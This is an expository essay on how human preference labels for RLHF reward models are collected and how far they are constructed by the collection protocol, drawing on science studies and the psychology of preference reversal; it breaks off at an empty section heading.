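# Human preference labels as constructed data in reward modeling

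## Background: from a rater's choice to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Companies use it mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rater, usually a paid contractor, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to build a second program, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

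Reward models are trained on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) aimed the method at tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Raters compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

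Without a formula for judging responses, developers have to use the labels as ground truth, the data they treat as correct when they train or test a model. Each label records what one person chose on a particular screen, under particular instructions, usually for pay. How much the choice depends on the responses and how much on these conditions is an empirical question, and asking it does not imply that the labels are worthless.

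### One comparison, step by step

The standard version of the procedure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. First, raters write good answers to a set of prompts (the text users give the model), and the developers train the language model to imitate the answers. The second step is comparisons, and the third is reinforcement learning.

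Suppose a rater compares two responses to a prompt from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), in which a user asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other is a longer plan with headings, numbered steps and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The rater picks the plan.

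Projects differ in how they record a rater's choice. Christiano and colleagues stored the two items with a pair of weights. A clear choice put all the weight on one item, and a tie split it evenly. The researchers left out comparisons the rater could not make. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let raters mark how strong their preference was. They dropped every comparison at the weakest level and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight. A rater who found the sleep plan vastly better therefore left the same record as one who found it moderately better, and a rater who had only the weakest preference left none. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs from a ranking of four and 36 from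 a ranking of nine.

The developers then fit the reward model to these pairs. It starts as a copy of the language model from the first step, altered to return a single number instead of text. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language model from producing strange text that scores well. Raters supply no labels in this step. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for it, and the raters' comparisons affected the language model only through the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, which trains the language model on the same kind of labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

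### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

To fit scores to choices, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

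Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101 and 100 give the same probability as 1 and 0.

The training loss measures how badly the model predicted the choices that raters made. For one label it is

loss = −ln P(the response the rater chose)

and training adjusts the reward model to bring down the average over all labels.

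Suppose the reward model gives the sleep plan a score of 1 and the single sentence a score of 0. The formula puts the chance that a rater prefers the plan at 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the rater chooses the plan, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chooses the sentence, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction is larger. Each choice of the plan widens the gap in scores by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other outcome, and each choice of the sentence narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. If raters choose the plan 73 times out of 100, these corrections cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore expresses the share of choices on a different scale. A real reward model is seldom trained on a hundred choices for the same pair, so it estimates such shares by generalizing from similar pairs.

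The score in this formula depends only on the prompt and the response. The formula has no term for who the rater was, what the instructions asked for, or how the screen looked, so if any of these helped produce the 73%, its effect becomes part of the score. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. This accounts for errors that fall equally on both sides, but not for an influence that pushes many raters the same way.

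Within those limits, the formula can fit well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted probabilities with choices it had not trained on. The two matched closely for helpfulness, and slightly less closely when they mixed in data on harmfulness. The choices were therefore regular enough to predict. But the training and test choices came from the same collection effort, so a steady influence of the instructions or the screen would have been just as predictable.

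### Three assumptions

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the procedure: the rater has a preference between the responses, the task captures that preference, and combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal.

A rater has a preference in the required sense only if she held the view before being asked and would still hold it on another day or in another context. That is easy to believe when one response gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong. It is less obvious for the sleep advice, because a rater who has never considered whether she likes headings in advice has to make up her mind on the spot.

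The task captures a rater's preference only if she and the developer mean the same thing by "better" or "helpful", and the wording and layout don't bias her answer. A rater might personally prefer a short answer but still pick a detailed plan because she thinks her job is to reward thoroughness.

Combining several raters' labels relies on their disagreement being mostly random error around a shared answer, so that the errors cancel. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a small test of this assumption. On pairs of summaries that enough people had judged, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If raters and researchers each find a shared right answer 83% of the time and err independently, any two of them will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters will agree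 with a researcher 78% of the time. The measured gain is consistent with the assumption, but voting would also make a group with a common bias look more united.

To limit costs, InstructGPT used a single rater for most comparisons, so it rarely took a vote among several raters. Training the reward model combined the raters' judgments by fitting one set of scores to many people's choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first two assumptions as matters of degree. They accept that many comparisons in which one response is clearly better plausibly meet all the conditions. They have doubts about ambiguous questions and questions about values, where a reward model may learn traces of how the question was asked.

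### The collection protocol and constructed labels

The collection protocol is everything that shapes a label apart from the responses: the instructions, the question, the screen, the choice of raters, their pay, the checks on their work and the filtering of their answers. Two groups with the same goal can choose very different protocols. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they spot-checked the quality of the raters' writing instead of their labels. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the preferences they trained on reflected the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the people who gave the instructions, and they called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect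 the data.

A constructed label is one that depends on the collection protocol as well as on the responses judged. For example, restaurant diners will probably give their meal a higher score out of five if the waiter asks them at the table than if they fill in an anonymous card the next day. Burnt fish lowers both scores, so both carry information about the food, but both also depend on how the diners were asked.

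Calling preference labels "constructed" is a weaker criticism than calling them "arbitrary" or "false". An arbitrary score would have no connection with the food, and a false one would misreport what the diner thought. The scores a waiter collects at the table may be neither, but they become misleading when someone interprets them without considering that the waiter was standing there.

### How often raters agree

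Early projects were small compared with the industry that followed. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. A separate group, hired without the screening test and whose labels were not used for training, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In Anthropic's 2022 data, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

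The gap between 73% and 63% is hard to interpret. The 73% figure compares raters who shared long written instructions, while the 63% figure compares researchers with raters who had mostly followed their own ideas. Agreement also varies with the raters' proficiency and the difficulty of the pairs. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The same agreement rate can also result from carelessness, close calls or real differences in taste.

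An experiment on the InstructGPT data gives better evidence that the labels reflect something raters share. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the held-out raters, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. This shows that the labels depend little on the particular raters. But all the raters worked from the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels depend on the protocol.

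### Use and disclosure as of 2026

RLHF is now one component of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable product. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and says it largely shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Early projects used between 50,000 and 200,000 pairs, while some later ones used millions. AI models now produce many preference labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Some products also collect choices from their own users by showing two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button.

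Developers publish little about how they collect preference data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For three of them, developers disclosed a good deal in early projects but much less or nothing in later documents. Only Bai and colleagues released their preference data, and only Ouyang and colleagues shared their full guidelines for raters. The newest Claude and GPT documents in the survey do not mention whether or how the companies use human data. Lambert recounts in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that even the InstructGPT guidelines later disappeared from public view until he recovered a copy.

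The explanation is partly commercial, since companies regard the data as valuable private property and their suppliers' standard contracts often forbid releasing it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Disclosure across the industry is no better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses what AI developers disclose, reports that in its first edition, in 2023, every company was opaque about the labor behind its data. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the latest edition, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

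*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), one of the exceptions outside the main product lines, documents a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It prints the exact instructions, which told raters to follow their own opinion rather than an outside standard. Outsiders studying how a protocol changes labels have to rely on datasets like this one, the early company papers and their own experiments.

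## How science studies describe the making of ground truth

Science studies is the field of social science that examines how researchers work, often by observing them in laboratories. When its scholars say that data are constructed, they mean that someone decided what to record, which categories to use and which equipment to use, and that different decisions would have produced different data. Most of their evidence on ground truth concerns things that people can re-examine, such as photographs and medical scans, which makes it possible to test how much the argument proves before applying it to preference labels.

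### Classification and raw data

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems such as the international list of diseases and the race categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every such system rests on social and technical choices with ethical and political consequences, and that the choices become hard to see once people use the system every day. Cases that fit none of the categories tend to disappear.

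*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) recounts how a collection of mushroom descriptions, used by machine learning researchers for decades, got its labels. They came from a field guide, and some of the mushrooms were of unknown edibility. The dataset puts these in the poisonous class and doesn't record which ones they were. This is a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat, but a researcher who uses the data to test whether a program can recognize poisonous mushrooms is partly testing whether it can recognize mushrooms of unknown edibility.

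Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) makes the related argument that data are never raw, because collecting, using and analyzing them always "cooks" them. Even the bare record that a rater chose response A over response B exists only because somebody picked the prompt, generated the two responses and asked the rater to choose. The metaphor is useful as long as readers don't take "cooked" to mean "spoiled". Data can be cooked carefully or carelessly, and the general argument gives no way to distinguish the two.

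### Jaton's account of ground-truthing

Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, describes one project from a two-year stay in a European computer science laboratory. Three researchers there were designing a program for saliency detection, or finding the parts of a picture that first attract a viewer's attention. They had to build their own ground truth, a process Jaton calls ground-truthing. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, divides the process into defining a problem, collecting and preparing the inputs, and labeling them with the desired outputs. A team then typically designs its algorithm on one part of the labeled data and tests it on the rest.

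Saliency had no ground truth for ordinary photographs until 2007, because people disagree about what stands out in them. Tie Liu and his coauthors solved this by narrowing the problem from "whatever first attracts attention" to "the one object that first attracts attention". From 130,099 images they kept 20,840 that, in their judgment, contained a single such object. Three workers drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team kept the image only if the rectangles overlapped by more than 80%. About 13,000 images remained. Nine more workers then labeled 5,000 of those, and the team used the average of their rectangles as the correct answer.

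The agreement in Liu's finished dataset was real, but it resulted partly from discarding the pictures on which people disagreed. Anthropic's researchers did something comparable when they dropped the weakest preferences.

The researchers Jaton followed thought Liu's version of the problem was unrealistic, because most snapshots are cluttered and full of people. They wanted a program that could find several objects in a picture, including faces, and rank them by importance. No existing ground truth contained such answers.

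The team first collected the inputs, 800 photographs mostly from Flickr, of which 632 contained faces. At one meeting they discussed avoiding a picture of basketball players, because a viewer who recognized a player might mark his face for that reason. They then hired 30 workers through a crowdsourcing company, for about $950, to draw rectangles around whatever the workers found salient. The team would have preferred exact outlines, but expected outlines from paid crowds to be either sloppy or too expensive. They overlaid tens of thousands of rectangles, used a standard formula to keep the areas that workers had marked most heavily, and spent a week tracing the objects in those areas by hand. They scored each object based on how many rectangles covered it.

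The team used 250 of the images to design its algorithm and tested it on the others, where it beat every published competitor. In June 2014 the reviewers for a major conference rejected the paper, mainly because the team had tested the algorithm only on its own ground truth. One of the researchers told Jaton that the older datasets were useless for testing the algorithm, since most contained no more than ten pictures of faces. Jaton adds that the algorithm would have done worse on those datasets than the programs designed for them. A year later the team submitted the same algorithm and data to a smaller conference, presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

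Jaton's conclusion that nobody can rank algorithms built on ground truths with different targets goes further than his case supports. Researchers can, for example, record where people look with an eye tracker and test which dataset predicts it better. Jaton does accept that people can compare the ground truths themselves, by their methods or their choice of data. His case does establish that a good score on the held-out part of a dataset is no evidence that the dataset was built for the right problem.

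Reward modeling follows the same steps, with "helpful" responses as the problem, prompts and model answers as the inputs, and raters' choices as the desired outputs. InstructGPT's test on held-out raters therefore used OpenAI's definition of the problem.

No developer can avoid making such choices. Jaton's 2021 paper cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learning program with no built-in assumptions can only memorize its examples and has no basis for extending them to new cases. Any program that learns therefore needs something from outside to define what it should learn. Jaton describes the resulting situation as "It could be otherwise", a phrase that applies equally to the best and worst ground truths.

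### Who decides what a label means

The researchers Jaton studied made their own decisions and argued about them in a cafeteria, but commercial labelers seldom have that freedom. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers, some of them at other firms.

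In one project in Sofia, workers outlined each damaged area in photographs of cars, then classified the type and severity of the damage. The client supplied the software, the list of car parts and step-by-step instructions. When the workers' labels differed, the company called them in to practice together, which its founder described as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The worker who managed the project day to day did not know what the client wanted the labels for.

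Another client asked the same company to sort faces by sex, age group and ethnicity. The client's list of seven ethnic labels included "Korean" and "Latino" but had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where the workers came from. The workers told Miceli and colleagues that the task was easy, and the project manager could not remember anyone asking a question about it.

In a trial project in Buenos Aires, a team had to count the vehicles entering a gas station and choose its own categories for them. It began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups and semi-trucks, and then was unsure whether an SUV counted as a car. The workers were uncomfortable with the ambiguity. The analyst in charge of quality said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

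Miceli and colleagues conclude from cases like these that labels reflect the interests of whoever pays for them. Workers took their doubts up a chain of reviewers, team leaders and quality analysts to the client, and rarely settled them among themselves. People at both companies described quality as doing what the client expects. Most workers did not feel that the labels were imposed on them, because the labels seemed self-evident. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that power is most effective when the categories it imposes look natural.

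The study gives good evidence of how clients' wishes reach the labels, but much less of how far those wishes change the labels, since nobody had the same images labeled for a different client or for no client at all. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected to find tensions over power. Some workers may have found a label such as "door" self-evident simply because the picture showed a door. Many of the workers in Sofia also had limited English and, as the researchers acknowledge, often could not give detailed answers, so "it's easy" may not have been all they thought.

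Workers with more standing have more say over the labels. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied labeling teams that included domain experts, people whose specialist knowledge the task requires. They found three patterns: principled design, in which a team works out its labels in advance; iterative design, in which it revises them in rounds; and improvisational design, in which it makes them up as it goes along. The car project resembles the principled pattern, though the client set the principles, and the gas station project was largely improvised.

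Muller and colleagues observed that the names and meanings of labels were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them". By negotiating, a group can discover that its categories are bad. The gas station team did not realize that "car" was unclear until an SUV drove in. A finished dataset seldom includes a record of such discussions, so later users can't tell which boundaries were obvious and which ones somebody settled in a hurry. Developers lose similar information when they treat disagreement between workers as noise, a practice that Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticize in their review of the field.

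### Mars and situated reliability

In 2026 this argument reached ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Högberg and colleagues, two social scientists and a computer scientist, urged machine learning researchers to stop treating ground truths as neutral facts and to report the choices behind them. Their evidence includes measurements made by instruments, where human judgment seems to matter least.

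One project trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and the model was right 74% of the time. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Part of such a gain is automatic, because confusing two kinds of rocky ground no longer counts as a mistake if they belong to the same class. Random guessing would also improve, from about 7% to 20% if the classes were equally common. Högberg and colleagues point out that neither set of labels is the right one in general. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover has to decide which differences in terrain matter and how much error the mission can accept.

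A second project cataloged fresh impact craters on Mars. It counted a crater as fresh only if one image showed the spot without the crater and a later image showed the crater. The project probably labeled some fresh craters "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed those spots before the impact.

Högberg and colleagues propose the term "situated reliability" to mean that a ground truth is reliable in a particular context and should not be assumed reliable in another. The concept has no numerical measure, but failures can illustrate it. In one set of open medical scans, undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. Högberg and colleagues recommend that developers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. For a reward model, this would mean collecting preferences on the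 same responses under two protocols.

Högberg and colleagues also answer four objections. They argue that ground truths are not simply the best available representations of natural facts, because other choices would have led to a different ground truth. They reject the view of experts as infallible oracles or neutral sensors, pointing out that medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier assessments. They accept that more data might improve a model's performance across contexts, but say it can't remove the element of choice. They concede that documenting all this takes work, but consider it necessary if people are to use the data properly.

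The last two replies are convincing. The first is incomplete, because a dataset can represent the facts well even if other datasets were possible. A city's road map and subway map show almost entirely different things, and both can be accurate. The reply about experts shows that they make mistakes, but not that there is nothing for them to be right about.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

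This literature often makes three claims about labels together: that they could have been different, that they reflect power, and that they correspond to nothing outside the process that made them. The fieldwork strongly supports the first claim. It also supports the second, at least for companies like those in Buenos Aires and Sofia. It doesn't support the third, and neither of the other two implies it.

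Mars is the clearest counterexample, because the investigators could choose 14 classes or five but could not choose what the ground was made of. A model that labels a dune field as bedrock is wrong under both schemes. The crater example also depends on such facts. Högberg and colleagues can say that the catalog probably mislabels some fresh craters only because a crater has an age regardless of the catalog's rule. More generally, anyone who claims that labels distort something assumes that it exists independently of the labels.

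Realists, who hold that measurements can capture facts that exist independently of them, can add that people build instruments too. Somebody chose the liquid in a thermometer, the width of the tube and the size of a degree, yet the thermometer still measures temperature. Mercury and electronic thermometers share hardly any parts, but both give a higher reading for hot tea than for cold milk. When instruments built in different ways agree, the most likely explanation is that they are responding to the same thing. This suggests testing labels by changing the procedure that produces them and seeing what stays the same.

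A client's power over workers can make labels more or less accurate. A client who insists that workers mark every scratch may get more accurate labels than the workers would have produced on their own. But a client can also give all the workers the same bias, and the client decides what the labels are about. Obedient workers using the list of seven ethnicities would have produced consistent labels, but that consistency would not have been evidence that humanity comes in those seven kinds.

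Some of the confusion comes from the word "arbitrary". In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jaton calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary" because people construct them deliberately. He is right if he means that the builders had other options, but not if he means that they lacked good reasons, since the saliency team in his own fieldwork had reasons for nearly every choice, down to the basketball players. Miceli and colleagues use the word in Bourdieu's sense, for categories that someone imposes at their own discretion and in their own interest, and they say explicitly that they don't mean random. A label that is arbitrary in this sense can still depend closely on what is in the picture.

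These criticisms are justified when aimed at "strong ground truth", Santini's (2006) term for a categorization that is valid regardless of how anyone measures it or who does the categorizing. Few labels meet that standard, but those that don't can still be informative.

### Tumors, craters and preferences

The replies so far rely on objects that exist whether or not anyone labels them. A tissue sample can later show whether a radiologist was right about a tumor, and a later spacecraft can photograph the same crater. People can therefore find and correct errors in such labels by checking them against the object.

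A preference label can depend partly on facts that can be checked, such as whether a response recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and partly on matters that no test can settle, such as the use of headings. Each label in the saliency project had the same mixture. One of the researchers remarked that people differ a good deal about which object in a picture stands out, but that nobody will argue about where a tree ends. People agreed on the outline mostly because of the tree's visible shape, while their choice of the tree depended more on the viewer and on how the team had phrased the question.

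People, unlike craters, also react to how they are categorized. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people take up the classifications society offers them, build them into their sense of who they are, and thereby change the classifications. Something milder could happen with preferences, though this is a possibility rather than a finding. People who spend years reading chatbot answers full of headings may come to expect headings, and later raters would then record a taste that earlier labels had helped to create.

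Smart and colleagues also make the strong claim that ground truth does not exist independently of the minds of developers and the workers who label the data. For preferences this is true in one sense, since a preference has to be somebody's. But something can exist only in a person's mind and still be there before anyone asks about it. A headache, for example, exists only in the patient's mind, but it was there before the doctor asked. The doctor's form may record it badly, by offering a one-to-ten scale that the patient finds meaningless, but there is still a headache to record. Psychologists have studied whether preferences, such as a rater's preference between two responses, also exist before the question is asked, and for many kinds of preference they doubt it.

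## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

A researcher can try to learn which of two things a person prefers by asking her to choose between them or by asking what each is worth to her. If she already has a preference, both methods should reveal it, just as a pan balance and a kitchen scale should both show which of two potatoes is heavier. But psychologists have found that the two methods often give conflicting results, and that they differ in a predictable direction.

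### Preference reversal

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared the two methods using pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same:

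safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

riskier bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safer bet about half the time but usually put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing one option while putting a higher value on the other is called a preference reversal. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one.

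Carelessness doesn't explain the result. In 42.5% of cases students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, while in only 3.1% they did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips around a fixed ranking could not produce such a lopsided pattern. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

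Reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, a student had chosen the safer bet three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, the most it could pay, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

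Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that one back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Of the 11 students the researchers interviewed, six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

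In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

### How the question changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, while a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the odds.

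People pricing a bet give extra weight to the amount they could win, partly because it is in dollars, like the price. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with things like movie passes and restaurant dinners. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect extends beyond gambling. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that program. People who are choosing can decide that lives matter more than money, but people filling in the number have to say how much money a life is worth.

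Slovic concluded that people often have no "master list" of preferences to consult and instead construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate this. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thought the evidence fitted the third umpire best. He limited the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and did not extend it to obvious dislikes such as being hit on the head.

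A rater can have a preference before she is asked and still give a constructed label, for example when she follows instructions that go against her own taste.

The betting experiments changed both the question and the presentation, because students saw the bets together when choosing and separately when pricing. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) kept the question the same and changed only what students saw. Students said how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more than those shown the larger. The difference between these last two groups was not statistically reliable by itself, but the reversal between seeing both dictionaries and seeing one was.

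Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see both dictionaries can compare the number of entries, so it counts for more in joint evaluation, when people see the options together, than in separate evaluation, when they see one at a time.

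Joint evaluation can give the better answer. Hsee (1998) compared a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces with a set that had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People valued the smaller set more when each person saw only one set, but valued the larger set more when they saw both. The larger set is worth at least as much, since the buyer can throw the broken pieces away.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* applies the idea to gambles. In that study, people preferred the riskier gambles when they saw each one alone and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or naming a price. Part of the original reversal may therefore have come from whether the students saw the gambles alone or together.

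Most preference labels come from joint evaluation. In the sleep example, a rater who saw only the longer plan might not know whether it was unusually thorough, but its length is obvious next to a single sentence. Hsee's hypothesis predicts that thoroughness will count for more when she sees both responses. His experiments don't establish whether that makes her label better, which depends on whether the extra steps are useful, like the intact plates, or useless, like the broken ones.

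### Answers without settled opinions

In an analysis published in 1964, Philip Converse found a related problem among American voters who had answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side both times, when 50% would have done so by chance. If 30% of people had fixed views and the other 70% picked a side at random each time, 65% would give matching answers, because half of the random group would match.

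The timing of the changes also suggested that people were answering at random. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but the 1956 answers predicted them about as well. A model in which some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well. Converse later called the unstable answers "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who hold no view on the question.

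Converse argued that badly written questions did not explain the unsteady answers, because people who had brought up a topic unprompted answered the same questions about it much more steadily. But *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply based on the same surveys, rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of the public had true attitudes, arguing that a person with a true attitude can still give different answers over time.

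Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered an explanation between these positions. They proposed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever are "at the top of their heads". Someone's answer can then change because she has several relevant considerations and no settled way to combine them. For example, a rater may value both thoroughness and brevity in advice about sleep. If she has just read five long responses, brevity may come to mind first. Her choice would still reflect something she values, though she might choose differently at another time.

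### The case that preferences come first

Economists had good reason to resist the idea that people make up preferences on the spot, since standard theories of choice assume that preferences don't depend on how they are measured. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit psychologists' findings of preference reversals as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even after Grether and Plott addressed 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including weak incentives and participants behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

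Plott later offered a different defense, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. Early answers to an unfamiliar question contain mistakes, which experience removes. For example, a person may order badly three times at a new restaurant before finding the dish she likes, even if her tastes stay the same. Braga and Starmer explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) that reversals would then be errors in stating preferences and would not contradict standard theory.

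A more basic argument that preferences exist before choice is that people have to construct their answers out of something. The students in the betting experiments already wanted more money rather than less, and they disliked losing. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that were nearly equal in average value, so the way they asked the question could change which bet the students favored. If the riskier bet had paid $16,000 instead of $16, nearly everyone would presumably have both chosen it and priced it higher. Converse also found some people whose views stayed the same, and attachment to a party was far more stable than answers on policy. Zaller later acknowledged that his 1992 book had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape and that people may not be able to express in surveys.

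Some experiments with practice and feedback support Plott. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In one of these experiments, the researchers ran the money pump on participants, who learned to avoid it and applied what they learned to new bets. Later experiments of this kind mainly lowered the prices people put on risky bets. This suggests that the prices had been wrong and the choices were closer to what people wanted, which would be reassuring for preference labels because most of them are choices. But Slovic cautions that a mismatch between prices and choices doesn't show that the choices are the true preferences.

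People in ordinary markets seldom lose money so directly by being inconsistent. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tested whether trading without a money pump would be enough to remove inconsistencies. Their 175 participants bought and sold bets in auctions, each repeated six times, and saw the market price after every round. At first they showed another well-known inconsistency, demanding more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, that gap in market prices was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

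Preference reversals hardly changed. With selling prices, 49 participants showed the usual reversal in the first round and 42 in the sixth, while the number showing the opposite inconsistency rose from 10 to 19. With buying prices, the number showing the usual reversal went from 39 to 41. The experiment is a fair test of whether market prices correct people's answers, but a weaker test of whether people can discover their tastes, because nobody played the bets between rounds.

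People may become more consistent without discovering preferences they already had. Loomes and colleagues describe "shaping", in which people move their valuations of a bet toward prices they have just seen, even though those prices contain no information about what the bet is worth to them. A rater who learns which answers her reviewers accept could become more consistent in the same way.

Raters also get little feedback that would help them discover a preference. The rater who picks the sleep plan doesn't find out whether it helped anyone sleep, and she may never have wanted such a plan herself. In the model in *Preference Discovery*, people are least likely to discover their tastes for things they rarely encounter, and a mistaken ranking can last a lifetime.

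### A swap that most participants did not report

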